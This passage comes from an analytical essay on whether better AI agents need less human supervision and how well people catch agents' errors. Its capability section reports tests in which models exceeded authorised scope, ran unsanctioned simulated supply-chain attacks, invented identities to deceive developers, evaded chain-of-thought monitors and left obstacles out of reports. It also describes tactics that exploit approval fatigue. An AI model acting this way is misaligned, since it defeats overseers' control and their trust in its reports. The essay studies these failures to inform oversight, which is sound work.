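| None | 37% | almost never |
| 55% | 64% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can complete tasks ten times as long as one that repairs none, with the same chance of success. Repairing 55% only slightly more than doubles the length. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten again, although the repair rate rises by only nine percentage points. This may partly explain why horizons have grown so quickly. METR's 2025 paper attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, which correspond to a lower *e* and a higher *r*.

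Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. In practice, errors probably cluster. If an agent makes no errors on half of its jobs and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step jobs succeed, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly across all jobs. A supervisor who can tell the two kinds of job apart benefits further because she can leave the error-free half alone.

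Errors can also cause further errors. An agent builds on its own earlier conclusions, so if the online shop's agent wrongly concludes that the database lists each customer's newest address first, it will keep choosing the wrong address. It will also struggle to repair the mistake, because it will check its work against the same wrong conclusion. An agent could repair 90% of its errors by fixing nearly every one that produces an error message and almost none of the others. The errors left for a person to find would then be rarer but harder to notice. A repair can also come too late, for example if the agent notices the wrong address after emailing the invoice.

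The formula is too pessimistic in another way, because it treats every unrepaired error as fatal. Opening the wrong file, for example, usually wastes only a few seconds. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing how much repair matters than for predicting how often a given agent will succeed. It still roughly agrees with the horizon arithmetic. If an agent's chance of a fatal error were constant per hour of human work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. These are close to the figures in the first table, which are four hours for 80% and ten minutes for 99%.

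### Consistency as a separate problem

Rabanser and colleagues report that higher average success has not brought much more consistency, but their exact scores deserve some caution. The researchers corrected a mistake that outside readers found in an earlier preprint's consistency calculation, and they describe their concept of reliability as a working one for measurement. The paper dates from February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

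Inconsistency is easier to overcome when there is a way to tell whether a result is correct. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task will succeed at least once in three independent attempts 99.2% of the time. For the invoice bug, the shop could run the agent three times and keep a version that passes the tests. For the customer addresses, no test can show which address is current, so three attempts may produce three different answers and leave a person to choose between them. Better models therefore reduce the need for supervision most where success is easy to verify.

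More recent results show that a new generation of models can sometimes become both capable and consistent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether three OpenAI models could break into and take over "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, which it describes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

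This is real progress, but a setup error had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Twelve successes out of twelve are also statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%. A company that planned to run the agent a thousand times would need more than a dozen test runs to tell whether the rate was 78% or 99.9%.

### How much help agents need at the laboratories

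OpenAI and Anthropic use agents more heavily than almost anyone, on work their staff understand well, so their own research is a favourable setting for testing whether better models need less help. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reports that it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

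OpenAI grouped tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, and success rates rose in several of these groups between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks in that group without intervention. If the overall success rate for the group was 70%, for example, they completed fewer than 35% alone.

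These numbers seem hard to reconcile with horizons of 16 hours or more. Timing may explain part of the gap, because OpenAI's figure covers six months in which its agents were improving, and the rate at the end may have been lower than the average. The tasks also differ, because a benchmark task has to include everything needed to complete it, while researchers often leave out preferences and background until they see the agent going the wrong way.

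It is also unclear how many of the interventions were necessary. A researcher who steps in after ten minutes may save an hour of computing, or may interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself. The cleanest test would be to let agents finish a random sample of tasks without intervention and compare the results with those from supervised tasks. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If the agent needed the most help in those cases, the true intervention rate would be higher.

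In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure includes only work done under human supervision. It therefore shows a rapid change in who directs the work, but very little about how much checking the work still needs, because Claude can lead a project while people supervise it closely.

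Another Anthropic figure fits the claim that better models need less supervision more directly: staff interventions per session fell by about 40% during late 2025. But if the number of sessions doubled over the same months, total interventions rose by about 20%. The volume of agent work also strains supervision at OpenAI, where agents work 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. Researchers who did nothing but supervise would have about 19 minutes for each hour an agent runs. In practice they have less because, according to OpenAI, people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

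### Capability and staying within limits

An agent can also complete its task well and still take actions that nobody authorised. It is harder to predict whether better models do this less. A more capable model should understand instructions better, including implied ones, but it is also more persistent and finds more ways around obstacles, which can include permission rules.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", or stopping before a task was complete, but was worse at staying within the limits users had set. It could go on without asking permission or use external tools even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026)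 reports that in some tests it also failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

This is one company's account of one model, but it is evidence that obedience does not improve automatically with capability. It also shows that developers can measure the problem and decide not to release a model because of it.

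AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compares generations of OpenAI models on a cybersecurity exercise. Some models carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install, although nobody had asked them to. AISI used language models to simulate the entire environment, so the agents' actions affected nothing real, and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. However, Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave GPT-5.5 fewer tests.

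The gap is probably too large to be chance. The smallest equal samples that would produce these two percentages are 48 runs each, with 14 attacks against 3, and even then a difference that large would be unlikely if the models behaved alike. Astra may have been more skilled rather than more willing to break the rules, since an older model might attempt an attack and fail. But AISI found that Astra also did other unsanctioned things more often, such as inventing identities to deceive developers, which makes it less likely that skill explains the whole gap. The distinction may not matter much to a supervisor, because an agent that gets better at carrying out the same bad idea becomes more dangerous.

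The agents might have misunderstood the limits. Clearer instructions may help, but they did not eliminate out-of-scope attacks in AISI's Astra simulations. Describing an earlier AISI exercise in which agents acted outside the test, OpenAI noted that the prompt had named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but that AISI had also given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. In the Astra simulations, AISI tried rewriting the instructions to explicitly confine the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

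Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who read the request and refused might have stopped some of these attacks. Better models may therefore create more opportunities for useful supervision, but someone has to be there to answer. A company that turned on auto-approve because a new model asked sensible questions would lose those opportunities.

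OpenAI's own tests point the other way. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The two sets of results can both be accurate because they come from different situations. A model can learn to respect a limit in the kind of test its developer uses without respecting it elsewhere. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its account of the model's tests, OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

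AISI's results have a similar weakness, because Astra may have behaved differently when it noticed signs of a simulation. It might have attacked more freely because it believed nothing was real, or it might equally have behaved better than usual because it suspected a test. The 29.2% therefore can't be used to estimate how often Astra would attack in ordinary use, where OpenAI's safeguards would also be on. AISI says only that the behaviour is possible outside a simulation.

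Another set of AISI tests shows little change between generations. In cybersecurity exercises, GPT-5.4 broke the rules by taking shortcuts or prohibited actions in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, The Decoder reports. The margin of error for GPT-5.4's 475 runs is about three percentage points, so these three rates are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview had lower rates, at 9.1% and 7.8%. The gap between the companies could reflect differences in training, although their models differ in many other ways too. Anthropic's models have also had this kind of failure. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

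The claim that better models will fix the problems therefore combines two predictions. The first is that more capable models will need less help to finish a task of a given length, which is probably true and has strong evidence behind it. The second is that they will also stay within their limits, which depends on whether developers train them to do so and can tell whether the training worked. The evidence for the second is mixed, with more capable models doing better on some tests and worse on others.

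OpenAI's next release did not settle the matter. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, having recently resumed training its most capable systems with internet access cut off. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers this a step backwards. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so an unchanged score would hide a worsening problem. GPT-6.2 Astra did show more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which gives his argument some support but doesn't alone show that the model behaves worse outside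 tests.

The same system card reports two changes that make supervision harder. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI had said that similar findings for GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show that the model can do this more than that it tends to. GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, which can cause trouble without any such instruction. If the shop's agent could not correct 40 of the addresses and did not mention them, the developer would have to find them herself.

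## Can people find an agent's mistakes by checking its work?

If the online shop's agent leaves 40 addresses uncorrected and doesn't mention them, the developer may still find them when she checks its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research on how well people find an agent's mistakes this way. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and shows the user its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

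### Working with the agent

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, people and agent together got the wrong result in:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site
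- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

In the one pizza order that went wrong, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries, so the cart should have held three items. The agent logged that it had added three, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant read the log, believed it and accepted the result. Checking the cart as well as the agent's own account would have revealed the missing item.

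The aquarium task was harder to check. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The aquarium also has separate prices for Washington State residents. The agent assumed that the family lived out of state, and only two participants noticed.

The 16 failures in 31 attempts therefore reflect both the agent's errors and people's failure to notice or repair them. Some participants also knowingly accepted a flawed result. One saw that the agent had found five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough. To measure how often people notice errors, the researchers needed tasks with fixed answers and an agent that had already finished its work.

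### Three shorter versions of the trace

Participants in the first study complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries of it. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation version explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying a museum membership would not bring guests.

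With each design, participants judged three finished tasks, two that the agent had answered wrong and one it had answered right. The counts below are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6 min 30 s |
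| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8 min 45 s |

The Specification did best, but each design had its own tasks, so its tasks may have been easier to judge. Even if the tasks were equally hard, a gap of six judgements out of 23 could be chance. Participants also spent longest on the Specification and returned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation version. Some found the checklist confusing because it separated the facts from the order of events. The confusion may have helped if it made them look at what the agent had done.

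### Faster checks, but no more errors found

For the last study, the researchers built the checklist of requirements and assumptions into the trace, so that clicking on a requirement opened the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard | New | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
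|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all judgements | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), when people missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* is an effect size, which expresses a difference in units of the usual spread between measurements. When participants correctly found an error, they took 41.2 seconds less with the new interface. Times within each group had a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds, so the difference is 0.67 standard deviations. A correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65, and the minus sign means less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen time with the new interface would be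 shorter than one with the standard interface in about two out of three comparisons.

The confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the time spent finding errors, it runs from a very large decrease to a slight increase, so even the improvement in speed is uncertain.

The reported averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two additional correct judgements with the new interface were both on right answers that people using the standard interface had rejected. The new interface did not improve error detection in this study, but 24 wrong answers per interface are too few to rule out a useful gain. If a better interface raised detection from 54% to 75%, a study of this size would find no statistically significant difference about two times in three.

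The rise in confidence is worrying but tentative. Its interval barely excludes zero, and the researchers calculated nine of them. If the nine intervals were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would exclude zero by chance 37% of the time.

When participants accepted an answer with the standard interface, their confidence averaged 5.0 if the answer was right and 3.6 if it was wrong. With the new interface, the averages were 4.7 and 4.8. The pattern behind the rise could still matter in practice, because a supervisor who rechecks whatever she feels unsure about would catch some of her mistakes with the standard interface but hardly any with the new one.

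All these participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, and many redid the task themselves in the browser. The researchers think this may have made the results for the two interfaces more similar. Several participants said they wouldn't go to such trouble in everyday life, so ordinary users may well catch less than 54% of errors.

### How errors get past a check

People miss errors partly because full traces are too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five agents worked together to determine which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at an ordinary speed would take about half an hour, longer than most people would need to look up the answer.

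Most steps in an agent's trace also don't help a reader check its answer. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, labelled every step in 96 recorded web tasks. Agents took about 12 steps per task, and a reader needed about three to verify the answer. The rest were scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

Summaries are short enough to read, but they leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 sessions from real developers. The reports referred to about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave a language model only the report and asked which kinds of action the agent had taken, it recovered about a fifth of the log.

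A summary is partly meant to leave things out, and nobody needs to know about every file the agent opened. However, reports covered just as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others, so people can't use a report's coverage to tell which sessions will need correction. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were false, but they drew no conclusion because the language model they used to check the claims accepted them much more readily than a human reader did.

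People also take a reasonable process as evidence of a correct result. When participants in the Microsoft studies wrongly accepted an answer, they often explained that the steps seemed logical or that they would have done the same. The Flowchart, which emphasised the sequence of steps most, had the lowest detection rate. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, and a summary of the plan won't reveal the error. Simply seeing evidence, such as a highlighted screenshot, reassured some participants even though the answer was wrong.

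### How experienced developers check code

Developers might do better, since they can read the code and run it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 people who used coding agents at work, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. Microsoft researchers conducted the interviews in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants also worked at Microsoft.

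These developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files the agent must not delete, drafted plans with it and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, perhaps because small tasks finished quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which they found harder than reviewing their own code because they had not written it. Whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to reread everything, since the agent might have changed something else.

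One of the four shortcuts developers used to save time was to review the agent's plan and assume that the agent had followed it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's results suggest that this is risky. They found that the further an agent's work departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan compared with the work itself. A developer who checks the report against the plan may therefore find that they match even though the agent did something else.

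Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several acknowledged that this depends on how good the tests are, and one argued that if people guaranteed the quality of the tests, nobody would need to read the code. But agents often write the tests too. If the shop's agent is wrong about the order of the addresses, its test may contain the same mistake, and the faulty code will pass.

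The third shortcut was to skim. One developer looked over the name and inputs of each function and asked about any that seemed unnecessary. Skimming can catch code that doesn't belong, but is unlikely to catch a plausible line that does the wrong thing.

The fourth was to trust the agent in areas the developer didn't know. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Someone who doesn't know a language can read all of the code without recognising a mistake in it.

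Not everyone relied on shortcuts. One developer approved every line in serious projects because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Others checked established systems more strictly than prototypes, which seems sensible, since a fault in a prototype does little harm.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. Their interviews support that explanation but can't show how well the shortcuts work, because nobody counted the missed errors. The tasks were also small. Reviewing the results of agents that now work for hours will be harder, and developers may need the monitoring they could skip in 2025.

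### When the result looks right

The checks described so far look for a wrong result, but in science a correct result can also be unacceptable if the agent reached it by an invalid method. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents performed routine analyses. In one test, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used the data from one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and the test would have counted it as correct. The researchers found the problem only when they reconstructed what the agent had done. With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

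Passi and Singh call this kind of reconstruction post-hoc auditing, and distinguish it from real-time monitoring while the agent works and steering before it starts. Auditing can uncover a bad method, but someone has to find the relevant steps in a long and scattered record, and the damage may already be done. Monitoring could catch an error earlier, but the supervisor has to understand the same kind of record while it is growing and the agent may be changing its plan.

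The lead researcher in the laboratory dealt with this by checking a few well-chosen signs. In a task that involved classifying leg movements, he first plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two curves did not alternate, something had gone wrong. This check is quick because it relies on knowledge of flies and doesn't require reading the agent's log, but it catches only some errors. Of the programming languages involved, Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB at one. If the agent passes data between them without adjusting, every label moves to the neighbouring video frame, but the code still runs and the curves still alternate.

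The user could steer the agent away from such an error by warning it about the numbering. But she would have to anticipate the problem, and writing out every detail of the method removes much of the benefit of delegating. The laboratory compared short prompts with detailed ones, and in one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt. The detailed prompt cost more to run, which surprised the lead researcher. His colleagues also worried that a detailed prompt would make the test meaningless by giving the agent the solution.

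From such cases, Passi and Singh derive four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. The shop's developer can stop her agent with one key, but that helps only if she sees the address script in time and understands why it is dangerous. Passi and Singh say the companies building the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention, and some into control, partly because adding a confirmation box is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent did.

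The laboratory cases show that these errors occur, but not how often they occur or how often people miss them. The scientists were evaluating agents and had good reason to look closely, so people who only want a result might catch fewer errors. These sources are also not fully independent. Passi also co-wrote the interview study and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than if they came from separate groups.

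### Would better explanations solve this?

People may miss an agent's mistakes because the records they check are badly designed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the failed runs it examined, information contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A display that highlighted the contradiction might let a person catch many of these errors.

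Zhang and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests of this idea. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages an agent based its answer on and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In one task, the agent was supposed to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but had searched in Highland Park, a different city. With HANSEL, a user could see the wrong location on the page and correct it there. Fourteen participants each checked four answers with HANSEL and four with an ordinary interface that offered source links and the full trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to notice these errors and submit the right answers.

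Participants worked faster with HANSEL, taking 130 seconds instead of 168 for each task they got right, and reported less effort. Accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the ordinary interface.

When these are combined with the final Microsoft study, people dealt successfully with 32 of 52 wrong answers (62%) using the new interfaces and 30 of 52 (58%) using the old ones. The totals are only a rough guide because the tasks and measures of success differ, and the new interfaces could still be moderately better. But it is unlikely that either design comes close to solving the problem, since people still failed on more than a third of the wrong answers.

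The gain in speed is still useful. At HANSEL's pace, someone could check about 28 answers an hour instead of 21. If they catch the same share of errors and use the time saved to check more answers, they will find about a third more errors in the same time. This supports the claim that better tools help, but in these studies they helped by making checks faster, and there was no clear sign that they made each check more likely to succeed.

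Developers of explanations could easily miss this distinction. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns traces into explanations for ordinary users and assesses them for faithfulness, completeness, language and overall satisfaction. None of these measures the share of errors that people find, and satisfaction may be a poor substitute. Participants rated HANSEL much higher than the ordinary interface for helping them identify problems (4.0 against 2.6 out of 5), even though they corrected only two more wrong answers with it. Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Both experimental interfaces offered something similar, so this would probably save time, but it needs a larger test before anyone relies on it to catch more errors.

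Larger studies may find better designs, but explanations that rely on the trace have limits that better design won't remove. In 28% of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the trace contained nothing before the failure that contradicted the error. An explanation can also repeat the agent's mistake. In the Microsoft interface, the researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. In the pizza order, a checklist made this way would have confirmed that the cart held three items. A more honest or accurate agent would reduce this problem, so better explanations depend partly on better models.

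Checks that don't depend on the agent's account avoid some of these limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that independent judges and a fresh look at the environment were the two kinds of control that reached most of the failures it studied. The shop's developer could compare the number of customers who have reported a move with the number of records the script changed. A difference of 40 would reveal the missing addresses even if the agent's report didn't mention them. The count would not reveal a record where the agent had chosen the wrong one of two plausible addresses. To find that error, she would have to ask the customer.

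## Does supervising agents weaken attention and skill?

People in those experiments checked a few answers in one sitting. The online shop's developer may supervise agents every working day for years, which could make her better at it or worse. Engineers faced the same question when they automated factories and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of an operator's job can make the rest of it harder. The operator still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and watching is poor practice for taking over.

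### What happens to people who only watch

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants. She cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target. Such skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent years only watching may overshoot like a beginner. The operator also has to take over at a difficult time, because a process that needs human intervention is probably behaving strangely.

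Bainbridge argued that knowledge fades too. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and the less they use this knowledge, the less easily they recall it. She reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would never acquire. The shop runs a similar risk if its senior developers learned to code by hand and its newest ones have always used an agent.

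An operator also has to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. If the developer is busy with something else when her agent asks to run a script on the customer database, she is like an operator who has just walked in and must act at once.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" probably takes even less attention.

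In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the effect of passive watching by giving people an expert system for a navigation task and then making it fail. Low situation awareness, or a poor grasp of what was going on, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working things out for themselves. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. They concluded that it affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions do not prevent it. If the same is true of agents, telling supervisors to be careful will achieve little.

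The comparison with plants and aircraft has limits. Bainbridge noted that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system can shut itself down, so nobody needs to take over in a hurry. A developer can likewise pause a coding agent that has changed only local files and spend half an hour reading its work. She doesn't have that time if the agent is already changing live records.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

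Even a rested person may have good reason to skim approval requests, so approval fatigue may not always be tiredness. In an invented example, the shop's agents send the developer 200 requests a day, one of them harmful. Reading them all takes 67 minutes at 20 seconds each, and skimming them takes seven minutes at two seconds each. Suppose careful reading catches the harmful request nine times in ten and skimming catches it one time in ten. The extra hour then prevents 0.8 harmful actions a day, so it is worthwhile only if such an action takes more than 75 minutes to put right. Skimming is the better choice if the harmful action is a stray edit to a file that she can restore in seconds, but a bad one if it is a script that overwrites customer addresses.

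A better model would make careful reading harder to justify. If a harmful request came once every ten days, reading for an hour each day would save time only if the harm took more than 12.5 hours to repair. Fewer harmful actions would get through overall, but the supervisor would be less likely to catch any given harmful request.

Skimming can also suit the developer when it doesn't suit the shop. She saves the hour, but customers bear most of the harm from a wrong address. She may not notice that skimming is riskier, because approving everything is right 99.5% of the time, and skimming leads to the same answer as careful reading on nearly every request.

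Economists explain such behaviour with the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of obtaining it, and the less they look, the more they rely on what they already believed. After hundreds of harmless requests, the developer believes that the next one is harmless too. If this theory is right, changing which requests reach her could restore her attention, but rest won't. If permission rules or automated approval handled 180 of the harmless requests, she could read the other 20 for 20 seconds each in the time it now takes to skim all 200. This works only if the harmful request is among the 20 she reads.

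Attackers can exploit the habit of skimming requests. WorkOS's *Approval fatigue is agent governance's next attack surface* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, describes a threat-detection rule that covers three ways to do this: making an agent send rapid repeated requests, describing a dangerous action as routine, and hiding it in a batch of harmless ones. These tricks would make harmful requests look more ordinary than the example assumes, so skimming would catch fewer of them.

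### Are supervisors simply tired?

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions tires people and makes their later decisions worse. If it is right, the developer would read less carefully late in a session even if harmful requests stayed equally common. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues tested the idea on nurses at a Swedish medical advice line in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (*Communications Psychology*, 2025). They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses.

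The main comparison was between nurses on two shifts that overlap in the early afternoon. Morning-shift nurses had by then worked for about 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while afternoon-shift nurses had worked for little more than half an hour. Calls reached both groups in nearly random order, so a difference between the groups' judgements would probably come from fatigue. The researchers also compared calls just before a break with calls just after one. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual urgency rating for a type of complaint and to choose higher, safer ratings overall. But in every main test, the data favoured no effect over the predicted effect by a factor of more than 22.

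The researchers did not measure whether the ratings were right, and a tired nurse who made more mistakes in both directions might not have shown either pattern. The nurses' work also differs from approving an agent's actions. A typical call lasted over six minutes and involved questioning a new patient, whereas agents' requests are short and mostly alike. The result therefore doesn't contradict the vigilance research, which concerns people who watch while little happens.

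Other studies have reported decision fatigue. *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) found 82 publications, in which 45% of the quantitative tests showed a significant effect. That is far more than chance would produce, but Andersson and colleagues argue that researchers have had too much freedom to choose which patterns count as fatigue. In their own pilot data, ratings varied with the time of day in a way that looked like fatigue but could equally reflect different patients calling at different times. Decision fatigue may exist in some settings, but it is a weak basis for explaining why people stop reading an agent's requests.

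Approval logs could show which explanation better fits people who supervise agents. If supervisors are tired, their reading time should fall during a session and recover after a break. If they are skimming rationally, reading time should depend on how often recent requests were harmful and rise when a request looks unusual.

### What a supervisor needs to know

Paying attention helps supervisors only if they can recognise mistakes, and it isn't obvious what knowledge that requires. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

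Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Claude also judged whether the session succeeded. A success counted as "verified" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests. A session counted as having hit trouble if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors or a frustrated user.

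| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Anthropic adjusted these rates for the type and value of the task, its subject, the month, and whether the user worked in software. A coding background mattered much less than knowledge of the task. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

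This challenges the simplest worry about lost skills. If the developer forgets some programming but still understands the shop's billing, she may direct the agent nearly as well. Also, most of the benefit came from moving beyond novice level, so a slight decline from expert to intermediate might make little difference.

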